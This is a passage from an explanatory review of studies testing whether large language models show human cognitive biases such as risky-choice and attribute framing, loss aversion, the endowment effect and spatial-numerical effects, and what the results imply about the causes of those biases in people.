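Attribute framing, as with the lean or fat beef, involves no gamble, unlike the disease problem. When Suri and colleagues described a medicine's features positively, ChatGPT rated its effectiveness 5, compared with 4 when they described the same features negatively. People's average ratings were 5.2 and 4.6. The two kinds of framing can have opposite effects. A negative description makes the medicine less attractive, so people avoid it, but loss wording in the disease problem makes the sure option less attractive, so people take the risk.

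### Six models and 11,519 choices

The earliest tests on chatbots were small. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave three chatbots the disease problem, and each chose one programme in the "saved" wording and the other in the "die" wording. An updated version of Google's Bard chose consistently when the researchers retested it in August 2023.

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand ran a much larger test, described in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote four scenarios: an outbreak threatens 600 people, a reserve fund may lose $600,000, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always keeps a third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps everything or nothing. They wrote each scenario in a gain version and a loss version, and paraphrased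 one of the two versions twice.

They also varied how many information cards a model could open before choosing. Each scenario had seven cards, on matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case, and the limit was zero, two, three or four. All the models answered without a reasoning mode. The table shows the framing gap in percentage points for the original wordings.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
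|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option at least 83 percent of the time under gain wording, and 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording.

With two cards, the gap was smaller than without cards in every model. With more cards, it kept shrinking in GPT-4.1, but in GPT-4o-mini it grew until it was larger than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 results with cards met that standard.

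Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, whereas loss wording had pushed the models towards it. Reasons to avoid the gamble would shrink the framing gap even if the models were just as sensitive to the wording, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that information weakens framing. The format also changed. A model without cards answered in one step, while a model with cards first had to choose which to open.

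The cards also restated the outcomes in both wordings. The Benefits card for the outbreak included the 200 people saved, and the Worst case card included the 400 not saved. In people, adding the missing 400 to the sure option makes the framing effect disappear. But when GPT-4o-mini could open four cards, it opened Benefits in 86 percent of runs and Worst case in 95 percent, and its gap was still 66 points. The missing half of the outcome therefore cannot fully explain the framing effect in that model.

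Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. There was no clear difference when they had opened more cards, but those estimates were imprecise. Every student saw the two gain scenarios first, and each topic appeared in only one wording, so the difference could reflect the topics or fatigue as well as the wording. The researchers say they cannot conclude from this design that cards reduce the framing effect in people.

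They also acknowledge that the four scenarios share one structure, that half of the models come from OpenAI, and that the 10-point threshold was their own judgment. In two scenarios, the gamble's chance of success was given as 10 to 50 percent. At the midpoint of that range, its expected outcome is 180 units, slightly worse than the safe option's 200. Without cards, the gap differed between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so the figures in the table reflect the exact wording as much as the models.

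### Deaths and municipal equipment

If emotion causes framing effects in people, and models have learned those effects from text, loss wording should presumably matter most in scenarios where people die. As a rough check, this table shows how often each model in the same experiment chose the safe option under loss wording when it had access to cards.

| Model | People die | Money lost | Equipment lost | Forest lost |
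|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3 235B | 84% | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 98% | 78% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% | 87% | 51% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 21% | 59% | 52% |

In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, deaths account for nearly all of the remaining effect. Without the outbreak scenario, their framing gaps are at most 3 points. But Llama 4 Maverick gambled as readily with municipal equipment as with human lives, and GPT-4o-mini gambled most with money. The models don't all gamble more when the loss would be more upsetting.

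Even for the two GPT models, emotional language is only one possible explanation. The outbreak scenario is almost identical to the textbook problem, so the models may have learned the published answers. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation. A study could distinguish between them by describing deaths in an unfamiliar setting, such as a mine rescue, with numbers that don't appear in the textbook version.

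*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that familiarity matters. The study tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of writing text. On the original disease problem, Jev chose the safe option in 100 percent of responses under gain wording and 97 percent under loss wording, so it seems almost free of the bias, judging by its choices.

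Loss wording raised the average probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 points but rarely changed its choice, so a study that recorded only choices would have missed nearly all of the effect. Jev's confidence score for two options is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the likelier one. The average score was about 90 percent under gain wording, which implies a probability of roughly 5 percent for the gamble. Under loss wording it was 16 to 25 percent, which implies roughly 40 percent for the gamble, still below the 50 percent needed to change Jev's choice.

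In an edited version of the problem, also with equal expected values, loss wording lowered the probability of choosing the gamble by an average of 11 percentage points, the opposite of the human pattern. Editing also changed Jev's performance on problems like the one about the feminist bank teller. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. The framing results are consistent with contamination, which would produce a human-like shift on the famous problem but not on a new one. However, the team tested only one edited framing scenario, and its topic may have caused the reversal.

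### Advice when the odds are turned round

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should go ahead with a treatment, an investment, a course or a legal claim. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Each of the 240 scenarios had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of a good outcome and was written in two versions. The gain version stated the chance that the good outcome would happen ("60 percent chance of success"), and the loss version stated the chance that it would not ("40 percent chance of not succeeding").

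The advice differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 groups, or 32.4 percent. Only 42 groups (0.63 percent) switched directly between "yes" and "no", and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 groups the advice went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Those two shifts make up 92 percent of the changes, so when the advice changed, loss wording nearly always made it more negative.

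To see how much of this was noise, the team repeated part of the experiment with three models and conversational versions of the prompts. Answers to the same prompt differed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions differed in 34.3 percent.

These results show attribute framing, in which describing one property of an action negatively makes the action less appealing. They therefore don't conflict with the disease problem, in which loss wording makes models take more risks. Association alone could produce the effect if text about failure often appears alongside advice not to proceed. The model may also be making a reasonable inference about the speaker, since an adviser who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting that the plan is a bad idea. A prompt saying that a coin toss had determined the wording could distinguish between these explanations.

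Stating both probabilities in a standard form almost eliminated the effect. In the test with three models, it cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the same as the variation between identical prompts. Telling the models to identify the missing probability themselves and rely on the underlying odds reduced the rate only to 22.8 percent. These models can subtract 40 from 100, so an inability to do the arithmetic cannot explain the difference. The wording of the prompt seems to affect their advice more than what they could work out from it.

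This resembles the effect of the missing 400 on people, but both the linguistic and the emotional explanations predict it, so it does not show the cause.

Wording can cause models to make errors even when the subject isn't emotional. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested models on simple numerical comparisons, which have a correct answer, and found that the words "more" and "less" in the prompt caused systematic errors.

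*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) compared people and models on the same sentences. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half of them positive and half negative. GPT-4 extended each statement with a clause of the opposite sentiment, and five people judged whether the result was positive or negative overall. All eleven models' judgments correlated with the human ones at 0.52 or higher. Both people and models changed their judgments more often when the added clause was positive.

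That is good evidence that models react to much the same wording as people, but weak evidence of a shared bias. A framing effect in the strict sense requires two descriptions of the same facts. One sentence in the dataset, "I love it! But it's too expensive", adds new information about the price, so a reader who becomes less enthusiastic has not made a mistake.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

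Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that they fell into two groups: conversational models, which were highly sensitive to whether a gamble involved gains or losses, and reasoning models, which were not. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. The 360 human participants were less sensitive to this framing than the conversational models.

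This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason, yet GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4 percent of groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6 percent, close to the average for all seven models. Ge and colleagues had also classed Gemini 2.5 Pro as insensitive to framing.

The two studies mean different things by a loss frame. In one of Ge and colleagues' problems, the gain version offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The loss version offers an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. These are different outcomes, not different descriptions of the same outcome. The consistency score is

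1 − average of |P(gamble | gains) − (1 − P(gamble | losses))|,

so a model gets a perfect score only if it reverses its preferences when the signs change. A model that calculates expected values will do this automatically. It takes the gamble for gains, because 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 is more than 3,500, and the certain loss for losses, because losing 3,500 is better than losing 4,000 on average. A very cautious person might take the certain amount both times. That is perfectly consistent, yet it gets the worst possible score on this problem.

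The score can also overstate how consistent people are, because Ge and colleagues treated all 360 participants as one chooser. If half of them take the gamble in each version, the score is perfect no matter how many individuals changed their choice. The human choices were more evenly divided than the models', so this probably explains some of the difference between people and conversational models.

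The conflict therefore mostly disappears. Reasoning helps when a calculation settles the question. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, knowing that a treatment has a 60 percent chance of success doesn't settle whether to take it, because nothing specifies how much success and failure are worth. In the disease problem, the calculation ends in a tie, so the choice has to depend on something else. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. But that result came from changing the outcomes, so we can't infer from it how a reasoning model would respond to the disease problem.

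### The same odds in different stories

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* found no general advantage for reasoning. The study gave seven scenarios to five models, two of them with reasoning. In each scenario, the model chose between a guaranteed half point, a 50 percent chance of one point and a 25 percent chance of two points. All three options have an expected value of half a point. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the scenario.

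| Scenario | Choice | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Riskiest option | 85.6% | 0.8% |
| Border dispute | Middle option (matching the rival's forces) | 74.8% | 32.5% |
| Business merger | Safe option | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Career change | Safe option | 87.2% | 41.6% |

In the championship game and the border dispute, models took more risks in the loss version, as people usually do. The framing had almost no effect in the merger scenario and the reverse effect in the career change. Textbook knowledge alone cannot explain these results, because the scenarios were new and a model that had only memorised the rule that people gamble when they are losing should have followed it in all of them. The paper concludes that models have absorbed different habits of judgment from the language of each subject.

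But the largest effect may be a reasonable response to different circumstances rather than a bias. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, while in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. Half a point would win a tied game but wouldn't help a team that far behind, so a sensible coach would change tactics. In the loss version of the career scenario, the industry is in decline and laying people off, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job. The border dispute is a better test because both versions describe the same incursion by the same rival and differ mainly in whether they call it a threat or an opportunity.

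The study also translated the choices into mathematical notation for GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The framing effect vanished, and the models answered that the options were equal at least 94 percent of the time in every condition. When they had to choose, both always took the certain option in both frames. This is consistent with the bias coming from the wording, but there may be a more mundane explanation. In its worked answers, o3 treated the value of each outcome as strictly proportional to its size, apparently because the problem defined it that way. If so, indifference was the correct answer to a maths question, and the result is little evidence of the model's attitude to risk.

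*FRAGILE*, a benchmark of moral, medical and legal decisions, is designed to change how a story is told without changing its facts. It varies which moment the story focuses on, how value-laden the narration is and how vividly it describes events. These changes reversed 28.6 percent of decisions on average, consistently in the direction the frame favoured. Telling the models which values to apply did not reliably prevent these reversals. Vivid narration can also carry emotion, so the benchmark is closer to the experiments on induced feelings than to the disease problem.

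### From models back to people

Suri and colleagues suggested that if ChatGPT shows framing effects, language may help to cause them in people. The argument is appealing because a model, unlike any human subject, seems to read without a body. If framing still affects its answers, perhaps the body plays no part in the effect in people either.

The trouble is that the model learned from people who have bodies. Let L be the linguistic account of human framing, E the emotional account and M the finding that a model shows the effect. Bayes' rule gives

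P(L | M) / P(E | M) = [P(L) / P(E)] × [P(M | L) / P(M | E)].

The last ratio is not far from 1, so the finding does little to favour the linguistic account. The ratio would be well above 1 if a model were much less likely to show the effect when emotion causes it in people. But even if dread makes people gamble, their writing links talk of certain deaths to the gamble, and a model can learn that link without the dread, so it would be likely to show the effect on either account.

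The finding does show that text contains enough information to produce a framing effect in a system that has no feelings, so emotion is not the only possible cause of this pattern of choices. It doesn't show what causes the effect in people. The twins with amygdala damage are better evidence on that question, even though there were only two of them, because their disease affected a brain region proposed as a cause of the framing effect, and they still showed the effect.

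We could learn more from models if they reproduced the details that distinguish the explanations of framing in people. The "at least 200" reading is one such detail. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) gave GPT-3 a version that said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". GPT-3 still chose the gamble 45 percent of the time under gain wording and 74 percent under loss wording. So the "at least" reading is unlikely to explain the effect in GPT-3, unless that early model failed to take account of the word "exactly". It could still explain part of the effect in people.

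Framing affects people less in a foreign language, a pattern known as the foreign-language effect. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* included a French translation of the border dispute, and the framing effect was smaller in French for all five models. On a scale with a maximum of 2, it fell from 0.64 to 0.40 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.43 to 0.12 in GPT-4o. The usual explanation for the human result is emotional, but it cannot apply directly to models because they have no childhood language. Suri and colleagues favour a linguistic explanation of the human result as well. The model result comes from one scenario in one translation, with 25 answers per model in each version, and French is a foreign language to a model only in the sense that its training data probably contained less of it.

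Attribute framing modestly supports the sorting hypothesis, because association is the favoured explanation in people and models show the effect. Risky-choice framing can't count for or against the hypothesis until psychologists agree on its cause. If they settle on emotion, the gaps of 27 to 79 points will be evidence against the hypothesis, at least for assistants. The visible-in-text prediction fits the results either way, because people write about both the danger and the choice.

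Nearly all of these results come from assistants, so post-training may have contributed to them. But in the cross-tuning experiment, framing scores depended almost entirely on the base model, which suggests that much of the effect arises before instruction tuning.

A more decisive test would change the training text. Researchers could remove from an open corpus all accounts of framing research and the passages in which people respond to risks, then train a small model on the rest. They would also need to train a second model on an equally large corpus with unrelated passages removed. If only the second model showed the framing effect, models would be learning it from records of human choices, and their behaviour would be little evidence of why people make those choices. If both showed it equally, the ordinary meanings and associations of words like "saved" and "die" would be enough to produce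 it.

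## Loss aversion, ownership and bodily number effects

Loss aversion tests the sorting hypothesis better than risky-choice framing does, because the drug and lesion studies suggest that the body contributes to loss aversion in people. The hypothesis therefore predicts that models will show little or no loss aversion, while the visible-in-text prediction is that they will show it. The experiments below leave emotion out of the prompt, so they measure models' default behavior.

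### One coin toss

Suppose a coin toss pays $11 on heads and costs $7 on tails. If we ignore the curvature of the value function, a person who gives losses λ times the weight of gains values the bet at

½ · 11 − ½ · λ · 7 = 5.5 − 3.5λ.

The bet is worth $2 to a person with λ = 1, who accepts it, and −$1.50 to a person with λ = 2, who refuses it. Its value is zero at λ = 11/7, or about 1.57, so a refusal suggests a λ above this, unless the person dislikes gambling for some other reason.

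Tak and colleagues, who also ran their experiments with induced emotions, offered models coin tosses with every combination of gain and loss from $5 to $14. They then fitted the formula

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G · G + β_L · L),

where G is the gain, L is the loss and σ converts any number into a probability. Acceptance and refusal are equally likely when

G = −β₀/β_G + λL, with λ = −β_L/β_G.

The first term is a fixed premium. Someone who simply dislikes gambling might want the gain to exceed the loss by $3 every time, which raises the premium but leaves λ at 1. A loss-averse person wants an extra gain that grows with the loss.

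### Choices close to expected value

The study's main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in reasoning mode. Its λ was close to 1. It also followed expected value in choices involving only gains, such as a certain $20 against a 40 percent chance of $55 (worth $22 on average). It switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more. The prompts for these tasks did not tell it to maximise its winnings.

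Reasoning mode probably explains much of this. With reasoning off, the fitted formulas for several models implied that they accepted more bets as the possible loss grew, which is a failure to follow the task rather than a preference. With reasoning on, a model can treat a bet as a test question and choose by expected value, whatever it has learned about people's dislike of losing. When Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30, its written reasoning repeatedly considered what the user might be testing before it picked the $30.

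### Estimates from other assistants

Marks and Vollberg estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ for nine assistants, using stakes between £0.20 and £12, and got values from 0.88 to 1.59. In the two models they examined more closely, λ was reliably but only slightly above 1, at 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5-nano. The largest meta-analysis of people found a mean λ of 1.955.

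Even these small excesses may not reflect an aversion to losses. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, every model except GPT-4o-mini usually took the sure amount. A model that always breaks ties this way will look slightly loss averse. The effect is easy to calculate for the lotteries that Yechiam and Tarabeih used, in which the gain was always $6 and the loss rose in steps of a dollar. They estimated λ as the average of two ratios, $6 divided by the smallest loss the model refused and $6 divided by the largest loss it accepted. A model that accepts every favourable bet and declines the even one gets

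½ · (6/6 + 6/5) = 1.10.

GPT-4o's estimate was 1.09 when its prompt contained no research paper. If it had accepted the even bet and refused the next one, the estimate would have been 0.93.

The same researchers also described a fictitious experiment to the models before offering them the lotteries. In one version, most participants refused to risk $4 for a chance of $6. In the other, most accepted even a loss of $6. Qwen2.5-72B's λ was 1.74 after the first description and 0.93 or 0.94 after the second. A model that accepts losses up to $3 and refuses $4 gets 1.75, and one that accepts up to $6 and refuses $7 gets 0.93, so Qwen apparently made almost the same choices as the people described. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no difference. GPT-4o's λ shifted less, from about 1.07 to between 1.22 and 1.26.

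These models can act as if they were loss averse when given a description of loss-averse people, which makes it more surprising that they don't do so by default. Coin tosses with a gain and a loss are the standard illustration of loss aversion, and a large corpus must contain many accounts of it. If training on such accounts were enough to produce the bias, the models should have shown it without the description.

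### A high estimate that depends on the units

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, report a higher λ of 1.54 for Qwen2.5-32B, which they estimated from gambles with amounts from 20 to 200. They take this to mean that the gain must be about one and a half times the loss for the model to accept a gamble.

That interpretation would be right if the value function had the same curvature for gains and losses, but the estimated curvatures differ. A gain of x is worth x^1.062 and a loss of x is worth −1.542 · x^0.932. For an amount of 20, this gives about 24 for the gain and −25 for the loss. For 100, it gives 133 and −113, so the gain counts for more. The ratio of loss to gain equals λ only when the amount is 1, far below any amount the model saw. At the stakes in the experiment, these estimates imply almost no loss aversion.

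The estimate of λ was also unstable. It fell to 0.80 both when the prompt told the model to play a man called Joseph and when it told the model to play a woman called Kelly. Gender cannot explain the drop, since it was the same for both names. The model may respond differently when playing a named character, or the data may not determine λ well. The fit for losses was noticeably worse in these conditions.

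### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four generations of OpenAI models with 747 people. In each session, the participant made 90 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse as people, and GPT-4.1 gave losses slightly less weight than gains.

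GPT-3.5's result is the hardest one here to reconcile with the strict sorting hypothesis, because the model shows a bias with a bodily explanation in the human direction. But GPT-3.5 also gambled less than people overall. The researchers' formula has separate terms for a general tendency to approach or avoid gambles, but they apply only when the outcomes are all gains or all losses. In a gamble that mixes gains and losses, a general reluctance to gamble could therefore raise the estimated λ.

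The instruction to maximise points could explain part of the decline, because newer models may follow it more literally than older models or people do. Choices also became more consistent from one generation to the next, as they would if newer models were more often calculating the answer.

| Models | Estimated λ | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode (Tak and colleagues) | About 1 | The model can calculate expected values |
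| Nine assistants (Marks and Vollberg) | 0.88 to 1.59 | Most models decline even bets |
| GPT-4o (Yechiam and Tarabeih) | 1.09 | Declining even bets gives 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Corazzini and colleagues) | 1.54, or 0.80 with a named character | λ describes stakes of 1, not 20 to 200 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 (Wang and colleagues) | From above the human level to below 1 | Instruction to maximise points |

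This evidence favors the sorting hypothesis over its rival, at least for recent assistants, but how strongly it does so depends on the human benchmark. If the true human average is 1.31, as Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found, several of these models are within the ordinary range. The stakes were also small, and Collins finds the human evidence weaker at small stakes.

A more important gap is that all of these estimates come from post-trained models. In the cross-tuning experiment, loss aversion seemed to depend on the instruction data. Researchers could offer the same bets to a base model and its assistant version and compare the probabilities each assigns to "accept" and "reject". If only the base model were loss averse, the bias would have come from text and post-training would have removed it.

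### Reported feelings favour gains

Marks and Vollberg tested nine assistants and a base model on a related question, how winning or losing money would feel. People in the original human study rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine assistants rated gains more strongly than losses when each outcome came in a separate prompt. On a scale from −50 to +50, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the very top, but losses of the same size only about halfway from zero to the bottom. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B showed the same asymmetry, with an average fitted rating of +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it.

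Given the base model's result, post-training is unlikely to be the only cause. The researchers suggest that the pattern may come from language itself, because positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones. They did not check this against the model's training data, and the evidence comes from one base model tested with slightly different prompts. If they are right, a model can learn a distorted version of a bias that is visible in text, because what people write about gains and losses does not accurately reflect how they react to them.

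The ratings also had little to do with the models' choices. For the two models the researchers studied closely, a formula based on a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices about gambles better than one based on the amounts of money. When the models rated all the outcomes together, the asymmetry mostly disappeared in GPT-5-nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5. A choice always involves a comparison, so the ratings and the choices may differ only because the first rating questions presented one outcome at a time.

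### Selling a mug for less than its price

The endowment effect is the difference between the lowest price at which people would sell something they own and the highest price they would pay for the same thing:

endowment effect = selling price − buying price.

People usually ask for more money to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues asked models about ordinary objects such as a plain white mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one prompt the model had just received the object, and in the other the model did not own it. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89, a difference of −$2.72. The difference was negative in every model they tested.

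Weak loss aversion cannot explain this. If sellers ask for more because giving up the mug feels like a loss, a model with no loss aversion (λ = 1) should produce the same price as seller and as buyer. Something else must lower the selling price or raise the buying price.

The researchers first suspected that the question led the model to answer as if the owner were clearing out unwanted things. They tried a version in which the owner wanted to get rid of the object, and the selling price was $3.84. In another version, the object was a gift that somebody else wanted to buy, and the selling price was $4.13. The higher price for the gift fits their suspicion, but both prices were still far below the buying price.

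They then suggested that post-training for helpfulness makes models favour a fair price over their own advantage. Corazzini and colleagues found something similar in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Gemma-7B offered nearly half and accepted almost any positive offer. The usual way to describe such choices is

value = own share − α · (other's share − own share) when the other player gets more,

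value = own share − β · (own share − other's share) when the other player gets less.

Estimates for people are about 0.6 to 1.0 for α (aversion to being behind) and 0.2 to 0.3 for β (aversion to being ahead). Gemma's estimates were in the opposite order, at 0.454 and 0.542. The exact figures are doubtful, because a player who accepts 1 out of 10 must have an α of at most 0.125 (1 − 8α must be at least zero). Generous proposals may also come from an expectation that the other player will reject a small share. Still, a model that offers half and accepts almost anything is behaving like one that sells at low prices and buys at high ones. The earlier *LLM economicus?* (2024) also found that models differed from people in their aversion to inequality, and that prompts could not always correct such differences.

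A simpler explanation for the mug result is that the model took the questions to be about the range of market prices. The prompts asked for the "minimum" price it would accept and the "maximum" it would pay, with both words in capitals. If mugs usually sell for $5 to $8, a model reading the questions this way would answer $5 to the first and $8 to the second. People show the opposite pattern with similar questions, but they may pay less attention to the literal words.

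Researchers could replace the experiment's price questions with a series of choices between the mug and a sum of money, which would remove the words "minimum" and "maximum". If the reversed effect persisted, they could run the test on a base model and its assistant version. If helpfulness training causes the effect, only the assistant should undersell.

Suri and colleagues found an ordinary endowment effect in ChatGPT, but their test did not involve money, so the two results may differ because of the task as well as the model. Neither result is evidence for or against the sorting hypothesis while researchers still disagree about what causes the effect in people.

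### Unknown odds and delayed money

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unstated mixture. Most models chose the first urn nearly every time, more consistently than people do.

The preference is not necessarily a mistake. Someone with no information about the second urn might also give it a 50 percent chance of producing a red ball. The two urns would then be tied, and the slightest suspicion that the second holds fewer red balls would decide every answer. To show an inconsistency, an experimenter would also have to offer a prize for drawing black. A person who prefers the first urn both times acts as if red and black each had less than a 50 percent chance in the second, which is impossible when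 every ball is red or black. The models' answers are therefore further evidence that they break ties in favour of the safer option, but only weak evidence of a bias.

The results for delayed rewards were stranger. A typical question offered $11 today or $25 in a week. People want a larger premium for a longer wait. The premium implied by Qwen3-4B's fitted choices instead shrank as the wait grew, as if waiting were attractive. Most other models also showed no sensible relationship between delay and premium. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, whose implied premium rose with the delay.

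These answers suggest that the smaller model could not combine the sum and the delay properly. They can't be explained by a lack of impatience in a model that never has to wait, because a patient chooser would take the larger sum, and nobody has a reason to prefer a longer delay for the same money. Like the results from models that accepted more bets as the losses grew, these answers provide little evidence about which biases text can teach.

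### Small numbers on the left

Other human effects seem to depend on having hands and eyes. In a typical experiment, people press a left or right key to say whether a number is even or odd. They respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect, short for spatial-numerical association of response codes.

Shaki and colleagues had to turn this into text for GPT-3, which has no hands and takes no longer over a hard question than an easy one of the same length. They replaced the keys with the words "left" and "right", and response time with the model's confidence:

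confidence = P(correct response) / sum of P(all permitted responses).

In one prompt, for example, the researchers told GPT-3 to answer "left" if a word named a number smaller than five and "right" if it named a larger one. Another prompt reversed the two responses. The researchers put spaces between the letters of each number word to keep the task from being too easy. The table shows average confidence.

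| Task | Small = left, large = right | Small = right, large = left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number smaller or larger than five? | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Is it even or odd? | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Even or odd, with a question about size before the number | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Even or odd, with a question about size to answer afterwards | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The human pattern appeared only when the prompt mentioned size. On the plain even-or-odd task, which is the standard one for people, GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern. The 0.45 in the third row is worse than guessing between two responses. GPT-3 may have ignored the instruction about even and odd and answered the question about size instead, with "right" for large numbers.

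Explanations of the effect in people include reading direction, an imagined number line and differences between the two sides of the brain, none of which obviously applies to GPT-3. Another explanation is that "large" and "right" both have positive associations, while "small" and "left" have negative ones, which a model could learn from text. Writing can also link numbers to sides directly, though the researchers found it hard to imagine how. For example, people write about rating scales with 1 on the left and 10 on the right, and a caption may number the people in a photograph from left to right.

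This result doesn't count against the sorting hypothesis, because none of the proposed causes in people is an emotion or another bodily state. It is also weak evidence against the broader view that models should lack any effect involving the body, because the researchers replaced the hand with a word and so tested whether "small" goes with "left" in language. The finding also rests on only eight number words and one model that is now several generations old.

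### Capital letters as large print

People compare the sizes of two things faster when the larger one also appears in larger print. Shaki and colleagues substituted capitals for large print in questions such as whether a COW is bigger than an ant. In all seven tests with animals, GPT-3's confidence was higher when the larger animal was in capitals. The increases were small, from 0.02 to 0.07.

The results for numbers depended on the wording of the question. When the prompt asked which number was "smaller" or "larger", confidence was 0.83 with the larger number in capitals and 0.79 with the smaller one in capitals. When it asked which was "less" or "greater", confidence was 0.82 with the larger number in capitals and 0.88 with the smaller one. "Larger" can describe letters on a page as well as numbers, but "greater" does not usually describe letters. The effect therefore looks more like a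 link between words than interference from the appearance of the text, which GPT-3 does not receive as input.

Like people, GPT-3 was also more confident when two numbers were far apart than when they were close. The researchers suggest that it may have something like the mental number line that psychologists propose for people. In the same test, GPT-3 showed no such effect with letters of the alphabet, and it was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. If GPT-3 has such a line, it seems to apply to sizes and not to order in general.

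### Which features of a concept text conveys

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested more directly what a model misses by lacking a body. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on questions that people had answered in two large surveys. The questions covered how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, and how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with particular parts of the body.

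The models agreed with people most on the first group, less on the senses and least on movement. The researchers compared this agreement with that between one person and another. They found no sign that the models fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how closely the models correlated with people on single features. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with people at more than 0.90 on how good or bad a thing is. On how much it involves the feet and legs, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4, and on visual experience they were 0.27 and 0.76. GPT-4 had also learned from images, and it improved most over GPT-3.5 on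 features related to vision. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the images.

These results suggest that language models learn from text how people feel about things much better than they learn which muscles people use. A writer describing a funeral, for example, will probably mention grief but is less likely to mention the mourners' muscle movements. Biases that depend on emotion may therefore be easier to learn from text than biases that depend on movement, although both involve the body in people.

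A model may know how people feel about something without using that knowledge. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models what came to mind when they were given abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The study sorted the responses into categories such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association, and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and mentioned emotions and inner states less often.

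When the researchers instead asked for direct ratings of how strongly a word related to qualities such as emotion, colour and movement, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the free responses. Random variation is unlikely to explain the models' low agreement with people on the free responses, because the models agreed with one another much more.

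Loss aversion shows a similar gap. GPT-4o weighed losses heavily after reading about people who do so, but barely at all otherwise. Even when a bias's trigger and effect are both visible in text, a model may show the bias only if the prompt makes the connection between them relevant.

### Hunger, pain and fatigue

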